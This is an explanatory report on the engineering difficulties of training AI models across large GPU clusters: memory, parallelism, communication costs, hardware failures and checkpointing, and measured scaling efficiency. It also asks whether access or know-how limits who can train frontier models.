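# Why training AI models on large computer clusters is hard, and who can do it

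## What training on a cluster involves, and the three claims at issue

Training is how an AI model learns from data. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little until the model's outputs come close to the right ones. Developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. This report also uses "GPU" for equivalent chips such as Google's TPUs. A node is one server, usually with eight GPUs and very fast links between them, though that number is starting to change. The DGX B300 server from the chipmaker NVIDIA still holds eight GPUs, but NVIDIA's DGX GB300 rack links 72. A cluster is a set of nodes on a common network that can work together on one job.

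Very large training jobs are recent. Meta (2024) wrote that it used to train a great many models on comparatively few GPUs each, mostly to rank and recommend content, and that generative AI had pushed it towards fewer, far larger jobs. Its 405-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs for later models. Most AI researchers still train on one to eight GPUs.

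### One training step

Pre-training, the first and longest phase, repeats the same step several hundred thousand times. Each step starts with a batch, a portion of the training data. For a language model, the data is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the GPU runs the batch through the model layer by layer and compares the model's predictions with the actual text. The size of the error is called the loss. In the backward pass, the GPU works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which shows, for each parameter, whether the loss would rise or fall, and how fast, if that parameter were increased slightly. An optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into corrections, then updates all the parameters, and the next step starts from the updated model. The developer must choose some settings, called hyperparameters, in advance, including the batch size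 and the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction.

Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a free online book on cluster training, puts typical batches for recent language models at 4 to 60 million tokens. The first Llama model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens at about 4 million per step, or about 350,000 steps. These steps must run in sequence because each starts from the parameters the last one produced. Extra GPUs can therefore make a step faster or let it process more data, but they cannot start later steps before the earlier ones finish.

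### Why one GPU is not enough

The most immediate obstacle is memory. During training, a GPU must hold much more than the model itself. The usual way of counting this memory comes from *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced one of the standard methods for saving it, and recent work such as *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same count. The count assumes that the GPU does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which are fast to compute with but imprecise, and that the optimiser is Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter.

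| Held in memory | Bytes per parameter | Model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Precise (32-bit) copy of the parameters | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 56 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

An H100, the GPU used in many of the large training runs of recent years, has 80 GB of memory. Training a model of 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes more than that.

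Sixteen bytes is one convention among several. Some software also keeps the gradients in 32 bits, which brings the total to 140 GB by Hugging Face's count. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) counts only 10 bytes, because it leaves out the gradients and the precise copy, and calls the result an absolute lower bound. None of these figures includes the activations, the intermediate results the forward pass saves for the backward pass. Activations take more memory as the batch size and the length of the texts increase, though a GPU can discard many of them and recompute them when needed.

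Newer chips can hold larger models, but memory is still a limit. Each GPU in the DGX B300 has 288 GB of memory, enough for about 18 billion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter, before counting activations. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives a total of roughly 12,900 GB for Llama 3's 405 billion parameters, including activations, which would fill about 45 of those GPUs.

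Time is the other obstacle. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it needed about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A B300 chip has a peak speed of 2,250 trillion operations a second, the figure that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses. At that speed, a single chip would need almost 90 years to train the model.

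### Dividing the work

Engineers can split a training job across many GPUs in several ways, called forms of parallelism. These differ in what they divide and in what data the GPUs must then exchange.

Data parallelism splits each batch of data among the GPUs. Every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The GPUs then exchange and average their gradients before the update, so that all the copies change identically. The whole model must still fit on each GPU.

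Sharded data parallelism (ZeRO, or FSDP in the widely used PyTorch software) also divides the batch, but each GPU stores only a slice of the parameters, gradients and optimiser figures instead of a full copy. With eight GPUs, each stores 14 GB of the example's 112 GB. The GPUs must send one another each layer's parameters shortly before using them, which raises the traffic by half, according to Hugging Face.

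Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across GPUs. A layer consists mostly of multiplications by large tables of numbers. Each GPU holds part of every table, computes a partial result and combines it with the others' results. The GPUs exchange results several times per layer and usually have to wait for each exchange before starting the next calculation, so engineers tend to keep tensor parallelism inside a node.

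Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU consecutive layers, say layers 1 to 4 on one and 5 to 8 on the next. Each GPU sends its activations to the one after it, and this traffic is light enough to send between nodes. However, a GPU sits idle while other GPUs are processing the data. Splitting the batch into many small pieces shortens the idle time but complicates the schedule.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many separate sub-networks ("experts") and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Different GPUs hold different experts, so tokens travel to the GPUs with the chosen experts and the results travel back. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this type, has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so the GPUs have little computation to do while tokens are in transit. NVIDIA's Megatron Core report estimates that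 without optimisation this traffic can take up to 60% of training time for such a model.

Large jobs combine these forms of parallelism, and the number of GPUs needed is the product of the splits. One layout in the Megatron Core report splits the tables four ways, long texts two ways, the layers four ways and the batch eight ways, which takes 4 × 2 × 4 × 8 = 256 GPUs. Every split reduces efficiency by adding messages, adding waiting time, or making calculations too small to keep a chip busy. Placement also matters, because the links between nodes carry only a fifth to a tenth as much data per second as the links inside a node. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) advises starting with data parallelism and adding sharding, tensor and pipeline parallelism, in that order, only when memory limits require it.

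### Synchronous training, and two measures of waste

Most large jobs use synchronous training, in which every GPU must finish a step before any can start the next. This keeps all copies of the model identical, but one slow GPU delays all the others and one dead GPU stops the job. Such stops happen more often as jobs grow. After a stop, the whole job goes back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and repeats any work done since. A checkpoint includes the parameters, the optimiser's figures and the position in the data. Foreman measured a checkpoint of 232 GB for a model with 20 billion parameters. That is nearly 12 bytes per parameter, about what the precise copy and Adam's averages take up in the table above.

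Two measures of lost capacity recur in the evidence. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into training the model; a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, defines it as the model's operations per second over the combined peak of all the chips. With the rule of six operations this comes to

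$$\text{MFU} \approx \frac{6 \times N \times T}{G \times P}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters in use per token, *T* the tokens processed per second, *G* the number of GPUs and *P* the peak speed of each. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for pre-training in steady running and 18% once the slow steps after restarts count too. Such a figure is not a grade for the engineers. Mixture-of-experts models do little arithmetic for their size, and recomputed activations keep a chip busy without raising its MFU, so comparisons mean most between similar models on similar chips.

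Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which a job makes progress that it keeps. Wan and colleagues report 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Salpekar and colleagues calculate 44% for synchronous training on 100,000 GPUs, because a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery leave 8 minutes of training in every 18. This figure is slightly too high, as it doesn't subtract the work lost since the last checkpoint. A job can do well on effective training time and badly on MFU, or the reverse. Multiplying the two gives roughly the share of the chips' theoretical capacity that the job uses, so a job with an MFU of 40% and an effective training time of 50% uses a fifth.

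### Three scales

"Large-scale training" can mean anything from a few dozen GPUs to a few hundred thousand. Three terms keep the cases apart.

| Term | GPUs on one job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research scale | up to 64, most often one to eight | a single eight-GPU node |
| Mid-size cluster scale | about 64 to 5,000 | Hugging Face's layout experiments, on up to 512 |
| Large cluster scale | more than 5,000 | the ByteDance job on 9,600 |

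The boundaries are a convention, since no standard exists and nothing changes abruptly at the 65th GPU or the 5,001st. A GPU count also doesn't measure computing power, because chips differ in speed. The B300, for example, has about five times the peak speed of the TPU v5p, the Google chip that Austin and colleagues use in their examples.

### Access, know-how and the three claims

A team may be unable to train at cluster scale because it lacks access or because it lacks know-how, and people often confuse the two. Access means the use of enough GPUs, on a good enough network, for long enough. Know-how means being able to train a good model on them, which includes choosing a layout, finding settings that work, telling a faulty chip from a bug in the code, and restarting a failed job quickly. Without know-how, a team may get very little out of its chips. Austin and colleagues warn in *How to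 Scale Your Model* that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations a second can easily run at a tenth of that rate if it spends its time moving data around in memory.

Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has one of the world's largest supercomputers but did not immediately succeed in training a large model on it. Foreman, who works there, reports that the team completed a 2-billion-parameter model, but that training of its 80-billion-parameter model, on 512 nodes, broke down within the first 14 steps. The team tried several optimisers. Foreman blames the use of a 16-bit number format for a model that large, and lists a gentler start to training and a cap on the size of the gradients as the fix. A lack of GPUs did not cause the failure, though this is only one case, and a team that can identify a fault is partway to fixing it.

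It is less clear how scarce the know-how is. In a book written to collect and share it, Hugging Face describes it as scattered across disconnected papers and often private code. Austin and colleagues think most machine-learning researchers could have done without it three or four years earlier, and that software may hide it from them again. But Wan and colleagues find that layouts and optimisations chosen in small tests are often not the best ones at large scale, and that small tests miss some bugs. If so, people can learn part of the craft only on a big cluster, and those without access to one eventually lack know-how too. This makes it hard to tell whether a particular team that failed or never tried lacked access or know-how.

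Three claims are at issue:

1. Moving from research scale to cluster scale is hard, in ways that money alone does not remove.
2. This difficulty concentrates leading AI capability in a few well-resourced teams.
3. Few people work at cluster scale.

The three claims need separate evidence, because any of them could be true without the others. The work might be hard, yet the knowledge of how to do it might spread quickly through open software and staff who change employers. A few companies might lead only because no one else can pay for the chips, in which case the second claim would be wrong about the cause of the concentration. And few people might have the skill only because there are few machines, rather than because it takes long to learn.

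Forecasts of how many organisations can reach the frontier depend on the answers, because an organisation with enough money can overcome a financial barrier but not necessarily a lack of skill. The answers also matter for public programmes that hand out computing time, which will disappoint if the recipients cannot yet use a cluster well.

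## What calculation predicts as GPUs are added

Simple arithmetic can test part of the first claim, that moving to cluster scale is hard. When a team adds GPUs to a job, each GPU does less computing per step, but the gradients it exchanges stay the same size. More GPUs also mean more parts that can break, and in synchronous training a failure in any one of them can stop the job. Every team faces both effects, though a skilled team can lose less time to them.

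### Computing time against sending time

With plain data parallelism, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the computing time of one step:

$$t_{\text{compute}} = \frac{6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens per GPU}}{\text{achieved speed}}$$

The GPUs must also add up their gradients so that each ends with the same total, an operation called an all-reduce. A common method arranges the GPUs in a ring and cuts the gradients into as many pieces as there are GPUs. Each GPU passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on, until every GPU holds the finished total for one piece. The finished pieces then travel round the ring once more. Each GPU therefore sends almost the full set of gradients twice, whether the ring has 64 members or 1,024:

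$$t_{\text{send}} \approx \frac{2 \times \text{gradient size}}{\text{link speed}}$$

This example assumes a model with 7 billion parameters, a batch of 4 million tokens, and GPUs that each achieve 400 trillion operations a second and send 50 GB a second. Those are the speeds Meta reports for its largest Llama 3 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At two bytes each, the gradients take up 14 GB. On 64 GPUs, each GPU handles 62,500 tokens and computes for about 6.6 seconds, while sending the gradients takes 2 × 14 ÷ 50 = 0.56 seconds. The two times are equal at 750 GPUs. On 1,024 GPUs, each handles about 3,900 tokens and computes for 0.41 seconds, but sending still takes 0.56 seconds.

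A larger model would not move that crossover, because the number of parameters appears in both formulas and cancels out. The crossover depends on the number of tokens per GPU, the speed of the chip and the speed of the link. For Google's TPU v5p, Austin and colleagues calculate that each chip needs at least 2,550 tokens per step, or 850 if the gradients can travel along all three dimensions of the chips' grid-shaped network. At 850 tokens per chip, a full pod of 8,960 chips would need a batch of 7.6 million tokens, which is ordinary for a large model. They conclude that data parallelism rarely hits this limit on TPUs.

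The figure of 750 is pessimistic for a well-tuned GPU cluster too. Nodes often have one network card per GPU. If the eight GPUs in a node first add up their gradients over the fast links between them, each GPU exchanges only an eighth of the total with other nodes. That takes 0.07 seconds, plus about 0.05 seconds inside the node at the 450 GB/s that *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) gives for H100 nodes. The crossover moves to about 6,000 GPUs if the two stages overlap and about 3,400 if they run in sequence. The same guide puts the H100's threshold at 2,475 tokens per GPU, which is the chip's peak speed divided by the node's 400 GB/s. A batch of 4 million tokens reaches that threshold at about 1,600 GPUs. So the crossover could lie anywhere from several hundred to several thousand GPUs, depending on the network and the assumptions, which is well beyond the eight GPUs of a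 single node.

Faster chips make the problem worse unless the network keeps up. *One Kernel for All Your GPUs* (Sul, Lim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that arithmetic speed rose 7.2-fold between NVIDIA's A100 of 2020 and its B200 of 2024, while communication hardware improved more slowly. A standard B200 node still sends 400 GB/s, so the threshold rises to about 5,625 tokens per GPU, by the calculation in *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling*. At that threshold, the same batch can be split across about 710 GPUs instead of 1,600. The guide treats NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks as the fix, because they let more GPUs combine their gradients over fast links before sending anything across the slower network.

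### The ways out and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to overlap sending with computing. The backward pass produces gradients layer by layer, starting from the last, so a GPU can send the finished ones while it computes the rest. The backward pass takes two thirds of the computing time, so overlap can hide up to that much sending time. Here is the worked case again, with and without overlap, using the simple link speed of 50 GB/s.

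| GPUs | Computing | Sending | Step without overlap | Step with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.56 s | 0.56 s | 7.12 s | 6.56 s |
| 256 | 1.64 s | 0.56 s | 2.20 s | 1.64 s |
| 1,024 | 0.41 s | 0.56 s | 0.97 s | 0.70 s |
| 4,096 | 0.10 s | 0.56 s | 0.66 s | 0.59 s |

Up to 256 GPUs, the exchange overlaps entirely with computation and adds no time to the step. Increasing the number of GPUs sixteenfold, from 64 to 1,024, makes the job only about nine times faster, and quadrupling it again to 4,096 shortens the step by a further 15%. Overlap also leaves less of each GPU available for computation, because the communication software uses some of its processing cycles and memory traffic.

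A larger batch gives every GPU more to compute between exchanges. With 16 million tokens per step, the 1,024 GPUs would compute for 1.64 seconds, which is again long enough to cover the time spent sending data. Meta increased the batch size while training Llama 3, starting at 4 million tokens for stability and later moving to 8 and then 16 million. But past a certain size, extra data in a step improves the update very little, so training needs more data in total to reach the same quality.

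The remaining option is to divide the model so that each GPU exchanges gradients for only part of it. Sharded data parallelism saves memory but doesn't help here, because the GPUs still exchange gradients for the whole model. Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters. If every GPU had to exchange all 810 GB of gradients at 50 GB/s, the exchange would take 32 seconds, compared with about 6 seconds of computing on 16,384 GPUs. Meta split the model's tables eight ways and its layers sixteen ways, which left each GPU with about 3.2 billion parameters. Exchanging their gradients takes roughly a quarter of a second, or at most half a second with 32-bit numbers.

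Those splits cost waiting and idle time instead. Austin and colleagues calculate that for most models tensor parallelism becomes limited by communication somewhere between 8 and 16 ways. Within that range it helps a lot. Combined with sharding, it brings the minimum on a TPU v5p down from 850 tokens per chip to about 100. For pipeline parallelism, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the ratio of idle to computing time as

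$$\frac{\text{GPUs in the pipeline} - 1}{\text{blocks of layers per GPU} \times \text{pieces of the batch}}$$

With 16 pieces and a pipeline of 16 GPUs, each holding one block of layers, the idle time would be 94% of the computing time. Giving each GPU eight smaller, non-adjacent blocks would cut it to 12% but would require eight times as many handovers. The number of pieces also depends on the batch, so this choice is connected to the previous one. When Meta doubled the job from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs and kept the batch at 16 million tokens, each copy of the model received half as much data per step. MFU fell only from 43% to 41%, but Meta had built its own tools to estimate memory use and speed for different layouts before choosing one.

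Calculations suggest that good layouts can keep GPU utilisation high as training runs grow much larger. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) used a simulator to search for the best layout at each size, and found that with most of the technology of the time, utilisation would start to fall at about 10²⁸ operations per training run, some 260 times the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations Meta budgeted for Llama 3. The result assumes that someone finds and builds the best layout each time, which takes know-how. Even on a faster, more expensive network, a poor layout may still leave the chips idle.

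The sending formula also underestimates the time needed in two ways. First, it ignores latency, the fixed delay on every message. A ring of 1,024 GPUs needs 2,046 successive messages, which adds only 0.04 seconds at 20 microseconds each, but a ring of 100,000 would add 4 seconds. Communication software can therefore replace the ring with a tree, in which the number of successive messages grows much more slowly. Second, distance adds delay. In the Meta network that Salpekar and colleagues describe, a message to another building takes 30 times as long to arrive as one within the same rack.

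The formula also assumes that every link runs at full speed. Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, cite measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. They simulated 16 GPUs on two nodes, cut one GPU's link speed by 50% to 88%, and found that exchanges with a fixed schedule slowed to the pace of that link. In the worked case, one link at half speed would raise every GPU's sending time from 0.56 to 1.12 seconds.

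### How often a job fails

Llama 3 also provides the best-known figure for failures. During 54 days of pre-training on 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about 78% of them from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Another 47 interruptions were planned. Dividing the GPU-days (one GPU running for one day) by the unexpected interruptions gives

$$\frac{54 \times 16{,}384}{419} \approx 2{,}100 \text{ GPU-days per failure}$$

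If each GPU, with its share of the surrounding equipment, fails at a constant rate and independently of the others, the average time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. It would be about 264 days for 8 GPUs, 4 days for 512, 3 hours for 16,384 and 30 minutes for 100,000. A week-long job would have a 97% chance of finishing uninterrupted on 8 GPUs, an 18% chance on 512 and practically no chance on 16,384. A researcher who trains on a single 8-GPU node can therefore go years without needing a working recovery procedure.

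Records from other clusters allow a rough check on the rate. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyses 11 months of data from two Meta clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes hardware trouble "almost every week" during the training of an open 65-billion-parameter model. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) collects figures for BLOOM and OPT, two earlier open models. The last column of the table gives each record in GPU-days per failure, assuming eight GPUs per node.

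| Job or cluster | GPUs | Record | GPU-days per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 1,300–2,700 |
| K2 | 480 | hardware trouble almost weekly | about 3,400 |
| OPT | 992 | over 40 interruptions in two weeks | under 350 |
| RSC-1 | jobs above 128 | 6.5 failures per 1,000 node-days | 1,230 |
| RSC-2 | jobs above 128 | 2.34 failures per 1,000 node-days | 3,420 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 interruptions in 54 days | 2,110 |
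| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 nodes a day | 3,480 |

Apart from OPT, the results are within a factor of three of one another, even though the largest job was more than 80 times the size of the smallest and the teams did not all count the same events. This is decent evidence for a rough rate of interruptions per GPU, but the rate is not the same for every job. For OPT, the formula predicts about 7 interruptions in two weeks, but Meta recorded more than 40.

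Kokolis and colleagues also tested the scaling rule. For jobs of 4 to 512 nodes on RSC-1, the observed time between failures was close to inversely proportional to job size. However, they report 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, while their failure rate implies about 29 hours. Their projections of 1.8 hours at 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes at 131,072 do follow from that rate.

### How much time failures cost

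The loss depends partly on how often the job saves a checkpoint. Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Suppose a save holds up training for *w* seconds, the job saves every *τ* seconds, and failures arrive every *M* seconds on average. Saving then takes a share *w*/*τ* of the time. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves, so repeated work takes a share *τ*/2*M*. The sum of the two is smallest when

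$$\tau = \sqrt{2 \times w \times M}$$

This is the Young/Daly rule, which J. W. Young published in 1974 and J. Daly refined in 2006. At the best interval, saving and repeated work take the same amount of time. Restarts take an additional share of the time, equal to the restart time divided by *M*.

This example uses Llama 3's failure rate, the 23.6-second save time that Foreman measured for a 20-billion-parameter model at Argonne, and a restart time of 5 minutes, which is the low end of the range that Kokolis and colleagues use.

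| | 512 GPUs | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 4.1 days | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Best interval between saves | 68 minutes | 12 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Saving and repeated work | 1.15% | 6.5% | 16.1% |
| Restarting | 0.08% | 2.7% | 16.4% |
| Total time lost | 1.2% | 9.2% | 32.5% |

On 512 GPUs, failures waste almost no computing time. On 16,384, they waste as much as leaving 1,500 chips idle, which is consistent with the effective training time of over 90% that Meta reports for Llama 3. The estimate for 100,000 GPUs is rougher, because the formulas work best when saves and restarts are short compared with the time between failures. A slightly more refined formula from Kokolis and colleagues gives a loss of 30% at that size. They compared their formula with simulations and found it accurate to within about 5%, even for jobs of 8,000 GPUs.

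The loss from saving and repeated work grows with the square root of the number of GPUs, provided the team adjusts the interval between saves. The loss from restarting grows in direct proportion. Restarting makes up 7% of the total loss on 512 GPUs and half of it on 100,000, so as jobs grow, faster saving helps less, and faster restarts, or ways to keep training during a repair, matter more. With a restart time of 10 minutes, the loss at 100,000 GPUs would rise to about 49%. Whether failures limit the size of training jobs is disputed, and the answer depends largely on recovery times measured on real clusters.

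Faster saving is still worthwhile at 16,384 GPUs. Foreman describes asynchronous checkpointing, in which the nodes copy the training state to their ordinary memory and then write it to disk in the background. This cut the 23.6-second pause to 5.4 seconds, which in the example would reduce the total loss from 9.2% to 5.8%. The first version didn't limit how many GPUs wrote at once, so on jobs of 512 nodes or more, the writes competed with the training traffic and made the job fail. Kokolis and colleagues calculate that for a 12,000-GPU job on RSC-1 to reach 90% effective training time, either saves must take about 10 seconds or the failure rate must fall from 6.5 to about 1 per 1,000 node-days.

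### Where the assumptions break

The failure formulas assume independent faults, a constant fault rate and a fixed recovery time, but none of these assumptions holds in real clusters.

Faults cluster on particular machines. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted numbers to seven nodes. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 "lemon" nodes that kept causing failures although they passed routine health checks. They report that detecting and removing such nodes cut the failure rate of large jobs (512 GPUs or more) from 14% to 4%. A cluster's failure rate therefore depends partly on how well its operators maintain it. Two teams with identical hardware could have quite different rates, and buying more chips would not remove the difference.

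The failure rate also changes over time. On RSC-1 it moved between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days within a year, as a driver bug, a new health check and a batch of bad network links came and went. A job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 4.7 hours at the lowest rate and every 40 minutes at the highest. The Young/Daly rule still works well despite these changes, because even an interval twice as long as the best one increases the time lost to saving and repeated work by only a quarter. Forecasts of how many failures a job will have are much less reliable. Salpekar and colleagues report a rate on 32,000 GPUs that implies a failure every 50 minutes on 100,000, but they give the actual figure at that size as 18 minutes, so something other than the number of GPUs must have changed.

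Recovery takes longer on larger clusters. Reconnecting the GPUs alone took Meta 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. The table above assumes 5 minutes at every size, so it probably underestimates the time lost by the largest jobs. It may also underestimate the time lost by small teams, because 5 minutes is realistic only if software notices the failure, replaces the broken node and restarts the job at any hour. If a job on 512 GPUs instead waits 8 hours after each failure for someone to restart it, the share of total time lost to restarting rises from 0.08% to about 8%. That is nearly as much as Llama 3's team would lose to all causes in the example with 32 times as many GPUs.

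## Controlled tests of speed: the same job on different numbers of GPUs

The calculations above assume a good layout. Timed experiments can measure how much speed is lost without one. Engineers keep the model fixed, change the number of GPUs or how the job is divided among them, and measure MFU or tokens per second. Some tests let the batch grow with the number of GPUs, so each GPU always has the same amount of work. Others keep the batch fixed, which is closer to a real training run, because very large batches add little to learning.

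### Tuning a single machine

In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues at Brown University timed nine models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on one to eight GPUs, the typical range among academics they surveyed. They tried nearly 3,000 configurations in about 2,000 GPU-hours. For each one, their software increased the batch size until the memory was full, timed three forward and backward passes and three updates, and extrapolated to the full training run. They kept each model's original hyperparameters so that only the speed would change.

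Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, would take 41 days to train on four A100s with default settings and 18 days with the best settings. Across the Pythia models, training was on average 4.3 times faster with the best settings than with the defaults. Of 20 combinations of model and GPUs, 9 didn't run with default settings, but all 20 ran with the best ones.

Most of this gain seems to come from three simple methods with no real drawback, which the team always switched on: compiling the model into code optimised for the GPU, using ready-made fast routines for some layers, and rounding numbers slightly during multiplication. The team then tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving methods, such as recomputing activations, sharding the model, or moving data to the machine's ordinary memory. The best combination was 2.3 times faster than the median one and 4.7 times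 faster than the worst. But the median combination was 1.7 times slower than using no memory-saving method, so the best was only about 1.35 times faster than using none. That leaves roughly a threefold gain from the three simple methods, although the averages don't all cover the same cases.

So tuning helps even on one machine, but it doesn't take an expert, because Khandelwal and colleagues released their search software, which takes about two hours per case. On a cluster, the same search would tie up every GPU while it ran. Two hours on 2,048 GPUs is 4,096 GPU-hours, twice what the whole Brown benchmark used, and a cluster has many more layouts to try. The team tested the software only on single machines, so it is unknown how well it would work across several.

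Adding GPUs inside one machine barely reduces efficiency. With tuned settings, training Pythia-1B would take 72 days on one A100, 36 on two, 18 on four and 9 on eight. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 488 days on two GPUs and 77 on eight. Training is more than six times faster with four times the GPUs, probably because sharding over more GPUs leaves more memory on each one for data.

### Adding machines

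Efficiency starts to fall when the job spreads over many nodes. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024), Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 8 to 2,048 H100s. They used only sharded data parallelism and gave each GPU two texts of 4,096 tokens per step. On small numbers of nodes, the GPUs could do most of their communication while computing. Beyond 128 GPUs they no longer could, and between 128 and 2,048 GPUs the throughput of each GPU fell by 37%. Sixteen times as many GPUs therefore processed only about ten times as many tokens per second. Power draw per GPU fell only from 658 to 620 watts, so each token took about 50% more energy.

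The simple sending formula doesn't predict this because it leaves out latency. Each GPU had 8,192 tokens per step at every size, more than three times the H100's threshold of 2,475. But NVIDIA's communication software supported only rings, not trees, for the two exchanges that sharding needs, so the delays grew with the size of the job.

Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's tables across two or four GPUs, recovers most of the loss. It makes the rings that carry parameters and gradients two or four times shorter. On 2,048 GPUs, adding it raised throughput by 53%. If that gain applies to the run that lost 37%, as the set-ups suggest, each GPU ran at about 96% of its speed in the 128-GPU job.

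This goes against common advice, including Foreman's, to add tensor parallelism only when memory requires it. Memory didn't require it for a 7-billion-parameter model here, so a team that followed the advice would have lost about a third of the possible throughput on 2,048 GPUs, without seeing any error message. Hugging Face's rule of thumb similarly recommends against spreading data parallelism over more than 512 GPUs.

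Hugging Face did a lot of work to find good layouts by trial. The team ran more than 4,100 experiments on 1 to 64 nodes of eight H100s, always with a batch of a million tokens, and kept the fastest layout for each model and cluster size. Including test runs, the total was over 16,000 jobs. The team also spent a significant amount of time on the engineering needed to run the tests at all, though the plan had looked easy.

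Returns diminish faster when the batch size is fixed. Fernandez and colleagues divided a batch of 32 texts among 16 to 256 GPUs and chose the best layout for each number of GPUs. MFU still fell from 40% to under 15%, so sixteen times the GPUs trained the model less than six times as fast. This is an extreme case because the batch was only about 131,000 tokens, or 512 per GPU on the largest job. But MFU also fell by more than 30% when they moved fixed workloads for models of 7 and 70 billion parameters from 512 to 2,048 GPUs.

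### Tests on up to 12,288 GPUs

The most detailed published comparison on large clusters comes from ByteDance. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a training system that ByteDance built on top of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's open-source training software. ByteDance trained a 175-billion-parameter model with both systems on A100-generation GPUs. The batch was about 1.6 million tokens for the first four rows of this table and 12.6 million for the others. The second column is the batch divided by the number of GPUs.

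| GPUs | Tokens per GPU per step | MFU with Megatron-LM | MFU with MegaScale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 6,144 | 53.0% | 65.3% |
| 512 | 3,072 | 49.9% | 63.5% |
| 768 | 2,048 | 46.7% | 61.3% |
| 1,024 | 1,536 | 44.7% | 59.0% |
| 3,072 | 4,096 | 48.7% | 59.1% |
| 6,144 | 2,048 | 47.8% | 57.3% |
| 8,192 | 1,536 | 43.3% | 54.9% |
| 12,288 | 1,024 | 41.2% | 55.2% |

MFU depends more on the amount of data per GPU than on the number of GPUs. With 2,048 tokens per GPU, Megatron-LM reached 46.7% on 768 GPUs and 47.8% on 6,144. With 1,536 tokens per GPU, it reached 44.7% on 1,024 GPUs and 43.3% on 8,192. In both cases, the eightfold increase in GPUs barely changed Megatron-LM's MFU and lowered MegaScale's by about four points. In a second test, with a 530-billion-parameter model and a batch that grew with the cluster, Megatron-LM's MFU fell by less than two points between 2,240 and 11,200 GPUs, and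 MegaScale's stayed at about 54%.

That looks very different from the 37% loss on 2,048 H100s. Part of the difference comes from the layout, and part may come from the different chips and models. ByteDance split the 175-billion-parameter model's tables eight ways and its layers eight ways, so 64 GPUs shared each copy of the model. With 12,288 GPUs there were 192 copies, so each ring for exchanging gradients needed only 192 members.

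The gap between the two systems is worth a lot of hardware. To match MegaScale's throughput on 12,288 GPUs, Megatron-LM would need more than 4,000 extra GPUs, even if its MFU fell no further. However, not all of that gap comes from better engineering. Jiang and colleagues also added their changes one at a time on 256 GPUs:

| Change | MFU afterwards | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, batch of 256 texts | 47.7% | |
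| Two changes to the model's design | 53.3% | 5.6 |
| Overlapping communication with computation | 59.5% | 6.2 |
| Faster routines for some operations | 61.2% | 1.7 |
| Other engineering, such as faster data loading | 62.3% | 1.1 |
| A different optimiser, with three times the batch | 65.3% | 3.0 |

The first gain comes from training a slightly different model, and the last from a larger batch. The comparison on up to 12,288 GPUs gave both systems the same batch, so the last gain isn't part of the gap there. Engineering accounts for 9 of the remaining 14.6 points. If the same proportion held on 12,288 GPUs, the engineering alone would be worth roughly 2,500 GPUs, which is still a large advantage for a team that knows how to do it.

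### One optimisation, step by step

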